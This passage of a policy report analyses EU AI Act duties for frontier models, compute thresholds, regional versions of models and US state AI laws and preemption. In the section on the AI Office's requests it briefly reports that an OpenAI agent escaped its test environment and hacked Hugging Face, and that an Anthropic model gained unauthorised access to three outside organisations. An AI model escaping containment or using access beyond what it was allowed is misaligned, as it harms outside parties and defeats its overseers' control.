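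The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but gives few details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a timetable. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter from before enforcement began, the code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed at all.

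For a company that has signed the safety chapter, the main steps are:

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ FLOPs | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Settles a written framework for managing risks, with forecasts of dangerous capabilities |
| During training | Runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance |
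| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| By the release date, or up to 15 working days later in some cases | Gives the AI Office a detailed report on the model |
| After release | Monitors use, reports serious incidents and updates the report, usually at least every six months for its most capable models |

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a new model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it has until 12 April to settle its framework. Training may hardly have begun by then, so the company has to decide how it will judge the model's risks before it can test the model.

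In the framework, the company divides each serious risk, such as help with cyberattacks, into measurable levels of capability. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions.

It is easier to forecast a date than a particular model's capabilities, as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill showed. The code also asks for a general description of how the company's models may change over the next six months. A company can write this without predicting any test score.

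The company can choose when to test a model during training based on time, computing power or who has access to the model, and automated tests are enough. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal use, for example, was based on access. Early tests can still be falsely reassuring, because a model may improve sharply at the end of pretraining, as LLM-jp's did, or in post-training, as R1-Zero did.

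Samwald and colleagues allowed for this by requiring companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to cover later improvements in the model, poor elicitation and safeguards that users get around. Companies also have to do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", so a company that underestimates how much its model will improve may also make the margin too small.

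Post-training may continue after release, as it did for Olmo 3.1. If a company makes a change that could undermine its earlier judgement of the risks, it has to repeat the full assessment before customers get the new version. If it learns about a new capability from users, it has to update its report within a reasonable time.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

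The AI Office quickly began to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

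Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes the AI Office's requests to the two companies about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Its wording supports the AI Office's position, because it requires companies to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the AI Office is right, the Act could also cover the kind of reckless behaviour that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview before release.

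### Computing power as a legal trigger

Lawmakers were worried about what models can do, but they based the main trigger on computing power because companies can calculate it in advance. The European Commission also uses computing power for a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOPs, above which it normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission did not think it feasible to list all the capabilities that such a model must have.

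A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

LLM-jp's smaller model has 8.6 billion weights and was pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super uses about 12 billion weights per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a fifth of the threshold for systemic risk. Both teams could have calculated these totals before training, but they had no comparable formula for predicting how good their models would be at hacking.

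A trigger based on test results would also reward bad testing, because a company whose testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability would have fewer duties than a competitor with better testers.

The Commission itself calls computing power an "imperfect proxy". If a company used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for pretraining and then added reinforcement learning on the same relative scale as R1-Zero's (3.75% of pretraining), the total would be 9.96 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Yet reinforcement learning on that relative scale greatly improved R1-Zero's maths. Anthropic also attributes Mythos Preview's sudden jump to specific research advances, which a count of FLOPs can fail to reflect at all.

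The threshold also becomes outdated as the best models improve, because more models will pass 10²⁵ FLOPs without being near the frontier. The Commission is supposed to adjust the figure when necessary, and a company can argue that its model is not dangerous even though it passes the threshold. However, the company has to make this argument when it notifies the Commission. That may be before training, when it would have to rely on uncertain forecasts of dangerous abilities.

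The extra duties end when the Commission tells the company that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk if it turns out to be capable enough. A report from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, proposes combining capability-based triggers with safety tests. That would probably identify dangerous models more accurately, but only once there was a model to test. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide which companies should start preparing, as long as the Commission doesn't treat it as a measure of danger.

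### When one version for everyone is cheaper

A company that has to meet EU rules can sell the same compliant model everywhere or sell a different version outside the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined this choice when the AI Act was still a proposal. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, in this case because companies find it profitable to follow them in other markets too.

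The company has to build a compliant product for Europe anyway, so the question is what to sell elsewhere. Leaving aside any extra sales that a reputation for compliance might bring, it should sell one version everywhere if:

cost of applying EU rules elsewhere < cost of a second version + cost of identifying users + extra compliance work

Applying the rules elsewhere may mean hiring more people to oversee the system or losing customers who want fewer restrictions. Some of these costs grow with the number of users. For example, Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. But once a company has tested a model and written its report for the AI Office, selling it in Brazil as well adds almost nothing to the cost of either. Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models therefore give companies little reason to make a second version.

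The cost of a second version depends mainly on how early in development the two versions separate. If a rule requires different training data, the company needs a second dataset and a second training run. It must also test and improve two models, each with fewer users to cover the fixed costs and provide data for improvements. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking, and they expect companies to be more likely to offer a single product when a rule would require it.

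Creating a separate regional version can take very little work, even at a late stage. Tesla complied with European rules on driver assistance by restricting Autopilot's functions with a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can also show the notice "you are talking to an AI" only to European users.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected fine-tuning, a form of post-training, to be a cheap way to make separate versions of a language model. Olmo's post-training costs support this.

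Another company can also make the European version, as Perplexity did when it adapted R1 for Americans. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used far less than that.

Identifying users should be cheap as well, Siegmann and Anderljung thought, because they expected regulators to accept a good-faith check of someone's IP address or app store. (Such a check would not have satisfied the US order on Fable 5.)

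### How finding a problem late changes the sum

Suppose the EU prohibits something that a new model tends to do, and the company has to train the model to refuse or block the requests with a filter. All these figures are invented:

- If the model also refuses outside the EU, the company loses $8 million in sales.
- Identifying European users costs $2 million.
- A filter costs $3 million, an extra round of post-training $10 million and an extra pretraining run $300 million.
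- The model will be on sale for a year, and earns $4 million a week in the EU and $16 million a week elsewhere.
- If the company finds the problem just before release, repeating post-training delays the model by 6 weeks and repeating pretraining delays it by 26. A filter causes no delay.

The cheapest choice depends on where the company has to fix the problem and on when it finds out:

| Where the fix has to be | Choice | Cost if found before pretraining ($ million) | Cost if found just before release ($ million) |
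|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | One version everywhere | 11 | 11 |
| Filter | Separate European version | 5 | 5 |
| Post-training | One version everywhere | 8 | 138 |
| Post-training | Separate European version | 12 | 36 |
| Pretraining | One version everywhere | 8 | 828 |
| Pretraining | Separate European version | 302 | 406 |
| Any | No European release | 208 | 208 |

For example, if the company fixes one worldwide version in post-training just before release, it pays $10 million for training and loses $8 million in sales because of the refusals and $120 million because customers everywhere wait six weeks. If it fixes only a European version, it pays $10 million for training and $2 million for identifying users, and loses $24 million in European sales.

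When the company finds the problem early, the results fit Siegmann and Anderljung's account. A separate pretraining run is far too expensive, but a separate filter is cheaper than applying the rule everywhere. For a fix in post-training, using one version everywhere is $4 million cheaper than making a separate one.

If a filter is enough to fix the problem, discovering it late doesn't change what the company should do. If the fix requires post-training, late discovery reverses the choice, and the company should release the model elsewhere on time and a separate version in Europe later. If the problem is in the pretraining data, the company should not release this model in Europe.

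The example probably exaggerates the cost of delay, because some customers would keep paying for the old model. But halving the sales lost during the delays doesn't change which choice is cheapest in any of these cases.

### Delays in 375 model releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), shows that Europe has received some models later than the United States, or not at all. This should happen often if late discovery of a model's capabilities is a common problem, but the study found that it happened mostly for another reason. The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compared availability with the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay.

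They found that 11% of the releases were delayed in the EU or never launched there, compared with 7% for the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count a release twice if companies held it back in both places. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models for images, audio and live video seem to have faced bigger barriers than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU has enforced them more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models.

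This is fairly good evidence that late discovery was not the main cause, because a company can find out whether it has trained on personal data without testing what the model can do. But the researchers had to rely largely on what companies and others had published, and a company that found a worrying tendency the week before release might not say so in public.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This is weak evidence about the Act's future effect, because the rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and enforcement began after it ended. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of delays when they design AI rules.

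Delays also became rarer over time, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that companies had become better at complying and more eager to sell widely, and that regulators had made the law clearer.

### Delay, missing feature or separate model?

A company that releases a model late in the EU could be training a European version, but it could also be waiting for legal clarity or leaving out a feature. Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build it into their own software on the same day as Americans. The model itself was therefore probably not the obstacle, and Anthropic would not have needed to train a separate version.

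Most of the delays in GovAI's data look like waits for legal clarity, because data protection played a role in them and they declined as regulators explained the rules.

In June 2026, Apple said it would not bring Siri AI, its new version of Siri, to iPhones and iPads in the EU for now, and gave no date. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals. The dispute was not about a newly discovered ability.

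Some of the recent gaps in European access began in the United States. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than regulation. In June, OpenAI restricted the limited release of a new model to the US, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The EU also waited about three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

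GovAI's data can't show whether any company has trained a separate model for Europe. The study tracked release dates, so it would presumably count a European version as on time if it came out on the same day as the American one. The public might not hear about such a version from regulators either. Companies that follow the code have to tell the AI Office about a model's different versions, including differences in their safeguards, but they publish only summaries, and only when necessary to deal with the risks. In September, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports.

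The Danish adaptation of FlexOlmo comes fairly close to a separately trained European model, but it is a research project, so it doesn't show that a commercial developer would find such a model worth the money.

Stricter rules about training data would give companies the strongest reason to pretrain a separate European model. The EU is reviewing its copyright rules, including those in the AI Act, and Euronews warns that applying them too rigidly could make advanced models harder to get in Europe. With the invented costs above, a separate pretraining run planned from the start would be worth the money only if European sales and the cost of applying the EU rule worldwide each exceeded $302 million. Otherwise the company would do better to follow the rule everywhere or not sell the model in Europe.

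## US state laws: can a model be trained for each state?

A company that sells its model across the United States could face fifty different sets of AI rules. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks states should leave the training of the most advanced models to the federal government. He argues that companies can't train a separate model for each state, so a state that changes how a model is trained changes it for the whole country. He made this argument in a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Frazier, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*) and in two essays.

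### Why one state's rule could bind the country

The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* describes training as "not a modular process". It takes several months, and a company can't easily split it by jurisdiction. Frazier adds in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that training even two models, one for the San Francisco Bay Area and one for everybody else, would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

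No developer will train a separate model for each of the fifty states. If each training run took three months, fifty in a row would take twelve and a half years, and fifty at once would need fifty times as many chips as a single run. At $300 million per run, all fifty would cost $15 billion.

A second model for one large state is easier to justify. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year in the US (an invented figure) and its sales follow population. California, with about 12% of the population, would bring in $2.4 billion, eight times the cost of a $300 million training run. Colorado, with less than 2%, would bring in about $350 million, which barely covers the run. But the company would usually save money by following California's rule everywhere, as it would with most European rules on training data, so a large state's rule spreads to the whole country. If a small state passes its own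 rule, the company may stop offering the model there.

Frazier objects to this on democratic grounds as well as economic ones. People in Ohio get a model shaped by California legislators they can't vote out. He notes that the sponsor of New York's AI safety act promised to protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world", which he takes as an admission that New York was trying to regulate beyond its borders. He also thinks state rules will delay models for everyone, because companies will have to change their training schedules.

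### Where late discovery comes in

A supporter of state laws could reply that companies should read the laws first and design the model to fit. The best answer to that reply runs as follows:

1. A state forbids models to behave in a certain way.
2. The developer can't tell before pretraining whether its model will behave that way. It finds out near the end of post-training, or from users.
3. By then it has one set of weights for all fifty states, and training another would take months.
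4. It must therefore change the model for everyone or withdraw it from that state.

Frazier never states step 2. He comes closest in his *First Principles* essay, where he writes that training a second model "rests on uncertain and evolving technical realities", but this could equally refer to changing training methods. In his other two pieces, he relies on how long training takes, what it costs and how hard it is to divide. The critics discussed below don't answer step 2, presumably because nobody had raised it with them.

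The step strengthens the argument by explaining why planning ahead may not help. It also weakens the argument, because developers usually discover late how a model behaves, and they can usually change its behavior without new pretraining, as Perplexity did with R1. Such late changes are also the easiest to make for only one state. Rules that would require new pretraining mostly concern the data, and developers can follow those from the start.

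The whole argument works only if a rule requires new pretraining and depends on something the developer could not have foreseen. One example might be a ban on models that *can* help someone design a dangerous virus, regardless of any filters added to them. The developer might discover this ability in the last weeks of training and find that further post-training hid it without removing it.

The argument also works better for companies that publish their weights. These companies have no server that could check users' locations, and people in every state download the same file. If a state held such a company responsible for whatever the downloaded model did there, the company would have to change the weights for everyone.

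Even if each round of post-training is cheap, a company with a separate version for each state would have to test every version, and test it again after each later change. Fifty versions with monthly updates would mean 600 rounds of testing a year. That is a good reason to want few versions, but it doesn't show that separate versions are impossible.

### Pigs and the dormant Commerce Clause

Frazier thinks the Constitution already forbids some of these state laws. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have inferred that this also limits what the states can do, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

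The core rule of the dormant Commerce Clause is that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on trade between states is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Some challengers have argued for a broader rule that would bar any state law that in practice controls business outside the state.

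The Supreme Court considered that broader rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in cramped pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce little, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. All nine justices refused to strike down the law merely because it had large effects in other states. The Court also rejected the producers' claim under the *Pike* test, by five votes to four, but most of the justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, so a company with better evidence might still win.

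Frazier accepts that states may cause some spillover of this kind, but says "a pig is a pig": the Californian law did not alter the product or make farmers replace their whole production process. Training a model under different states' rules, by contrast, produces different models.

The comparison with pork is closer than he suggests. The producers also argued that they couldn't easily divide their product, because cuts from one pig go to buyers in different states. The Court still left them to choose whether to run separate supply chains, apply one standard to all their pigs, or leave the Californian market.

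A better distinction is that the cost of separating pork for one state grows with the amount sold there, while most of the cost of a second model is fixed. A farmer who sells a tenth of his pork in California can convert roughly a tenth of his barns, but a company that pretrains a second model pays for the whole model, even if only a fiftieth of its customers will use it. A court could reasonably count that as a heavier burden if a state law actually required a second model.

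Critics of the constitutional argument point out that companies no longer have to treat the whole country alike. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because website owners had no practical way to tell New Yorkers from anyone else. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that location technology has undermined that reasoning. If a website can identify visitors from one state at a reasonable cost, it can follow that state's law for those visitors only.

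Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* applies the same idea to AI. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages. It reads the decision as recognizing that the internet has changed since the 1990s, and argues that companies can now adjust features by state. Anyone challenging a state AI law would therefore have to prove that complying is infeasible or excessively costly, not just complain about a "patchwork" of laws. *Paxton* was a free speech case, as the essay acknowledges, so courts may not apply its reasoning to trade between states.

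Locating users by state is somewhat less reliable than locating them by country, particularly on mobile networks, where a user's IP address may point to equipment in another state. A bigger problem with this reply is that locating a user does not give the company a model trained for that user's state. Location technology helps with rules that a company can satisfy through a notice, an instruction, a filter or a disabled feature, but not with rules about how to train the model. The Harvard essay assumes that state laws contain no rules of the second kind.

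### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

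New York's RAISE Act has changed substantially since Frazier criticised it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead of the prohibition.

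Colorado's law has changed even more. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the original act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of "high-risk" systems and required annual impact assessments. A federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement that has neither requirement.

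Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the replacement, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers of such systems must give their business customers a description of the intended uses, the kinds of training data, the known risks and how to monitor the system. Companies that use the systems must tell people they are doing so. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

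None of the three laws directly requires a company to give a state its own weights:

| Law | Requires different weights? | Tests, documents and reports | Duties that fall on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Almost none |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | Safety framework, incident reports | Almost none |
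| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | Documents for business customers, notices of important updates, records kept for three years | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review |

A company could write most of these documents once and use them in every state. It doesn't need to locate anyone by IP address to meet Colorado's duties on use, because an employer or a bank already knows where the job or the applicant is.

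The Colorado law also deals fairly sensibly with problems discovered late. A developer has to describe *known* harmful uses and limitations. If it later changes the system in a way that is likely to affect its results, it must tell customers within a reasonable time. A developer that discovers a new weakness once the system is in use may therefore have to rewrite a document, but the law doesn't require it to retrain the model. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and its terms of use forbid them.

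Developers can still have a legal reason to change a model's weights. In Colorado, developers can be liable under existing discrimination law when a customer uses their system as intended, so a developer whose hiring model favoured men might have to retrain it. But discrimination law long predates language models, and the developer could instead fix the problem in the software around the model or stop selling it for hiring.

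California's law can affect training by requiring a company to keep its own promises. For example, a company's published framework might say that it won't release a model above some level of danger without certain safeguards. If the company discovers late that a model is above that level, it could have to train the model further or delay its release. Anthropic's inconclusive test of Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached such a level. However, the company sets the level itself and needs only one for the whole country.

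The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions and doesn't let people sue companies that violate their rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### A harder case from Minnesota

A Minnesota law in force since 1 August 2026 bans AI "nudification", which means making a realistic image of an intimate part of a real person's body that the original photo didn't show. It applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software that lets users do this. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports penalties of up to $500,000. Grok's developer, xAI, says a company is liable whenever a user makes such an image, even if the company didn't know this could happen and didn't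 intend it.

If xAI is right about that, late discovery matters more under this law than under the other three, because a company can't know every trick that users will find. Suppose people in Minnesota make 100,000 attempts and a filter stops 99.9% of them. The 100 attempts that get through could cost the company up to $50 million. More training might lower the failure rate, but no developer can promise that it will be zero.

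The company still wouldn't need a separate model for Minnesota. It could turn off the editing of photos of people for users there, which would also block many harmless uses, and accept the small risk from users who hide their location. The law would be hard to satisfy because of its strict liability, and training a second model wouldn't change that. An exception for companies that take reasonable precautions would help far more than a second model.

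### Could two states make contradictory demands?

State rules can differ without conflicting. If one state requires a model to refuse at least 80% of certain dangerous requests and another requires at least 95%, a model that refuses 95% satisfies both. The same is true of deadlines. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a company discovers an incident on 1 March that is covered by both laws and poses no such danger, it can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states by 4 March.

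Two states' laws contradict each other when one sets a minimum that is higher than the other's maximum. If one state required chatbots to refuse at least 95% of questions on some subject and another allowed them to refuse at most 5%, no single pattern of answers could satisfy both. A company could still comply with one set of weights by giving the model different instructions in each state. It would need two sets only if the laws contradicted each other on training, for example if one state required developers to include certain medical records in the training data and another forbade it.

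The California, New York, Colorado and Minnesota laws contain no contradiction of either kind. Minnesota forbids companies from offering a certain kind of image editing, but none of the other three states requires them to.

The nearest thing to a real conflict was between Colorado and the federal government. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although the state had already repealed that law. The dispute is about whether a rule against unequal results pushes developers to distort their models' outputs. If a state required equal results and the federal government forbade the adjustments needed to get them, a company could not comply with both, even with a separate model for each state, because both rules would apply to the same users.

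### Separating model development from use

Frazier would let the federal government regulate how companies develop leading models and let states regulate how people use them. He encourages states to police deceptive practices and to require disclosures in particular settings. On that view, much of Colorado's new law should be acceptable.

A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives uses a similar division. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ("Preemption" means federal law overriding state law.) According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making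 or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

The draft Great American AI Act separates development from deployment, the moment when a developer makes a model available for others to use or copy. The essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* quotes the draft's definitions, under which "development" covers what a developer does to a model before that moment, including setting its training objectives, adjusting its weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still apply their laws to anything that happens at or after deployment, including the use of products built on the model.

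People disagree about how much would be left to the states. Charlie Bullock, an analyst whom the essay quotes, calls the override "sweeping". He expects courts to consider a law's effects as well as its wording, so a chatbot law might be overridden if companies could comply only by changing the training. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that this would affect very few laws. Many companies that build chatbots don't train their own models, so they must be able to comply in other ways. Idaho's law on conversational AI, for example, requires disclosures, protections for minors and procedures for users who mention suicide, all of which a company can add to a chatbot built on a model that someone else trained.

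The essay is probably right about most state laws, but late discovery of a model's capabilities makes the line between use and development less clear than the essay suggests. Suppose a state learns that a chatbot already on sale encourages self-harm in very long conversations and that filters miss most cases, so it orders the company to stop the behavior. The harm comes from use, which the draft leaves to the states. But if more post-training is the only fix, the company would in practice have to adjust the weights of its next version before releasing it, which the draft calls development. This could easily happen, because developers often keep training a model after its release.

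The argument about training also doesn't fit the laws that the draft would override. The clearest targets are frontier safety laws such as California's, because they concern decisions that a company makes before release. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* also names some of California's privacy regulations and AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to document their training data. These laws mostly require companies to write things down, which doesn't force anyone to train a second model. Supporters of the override can still reasonably argue that one national report is better than several state ones, or that catastrophic risk is a matter for the federal government, but neither argument depends on whether a company can train a separate model for each state.

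### The position in December 2026

By early December, Congress had not passed the House draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft, which senators were negotiating in September. It would override state AI laws, legally require AI companies to take care to avoid harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

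Some state officials also want federal rules. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and encouraged agencies to consider withholding federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The department announced an AI Litigation Task Force the following month. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Harvard Law Review's essay argues that this one relies on an outdated view of the internet. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports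 that the department set up another task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI.

In the Minnesota case, the Justice Department told the court that the state's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether to block the law. The trial judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

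That order doesn't support the argument about indivisible training. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists free speech as xAI's only legal theory, so the judges don't need to decide whether Minnesota's law burdens trade between states. xAI had also challenged Colorado's original act. When the state replaced that act in May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the pending lawsuit could delay the new law as well.

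States have meanwhile begun to enforce older laws against AI developers. On 14 October, eight attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under general laws on unfair and deceptive business practices. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. In November, New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

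The OpenAI lawsuits rely on the kind of law that Frazier wants states to use, and none requires a statute about training. If a company discovers a harmful tendency after release, a state can ask what the company told its customers, what it knew at the time and how quickly it acted.
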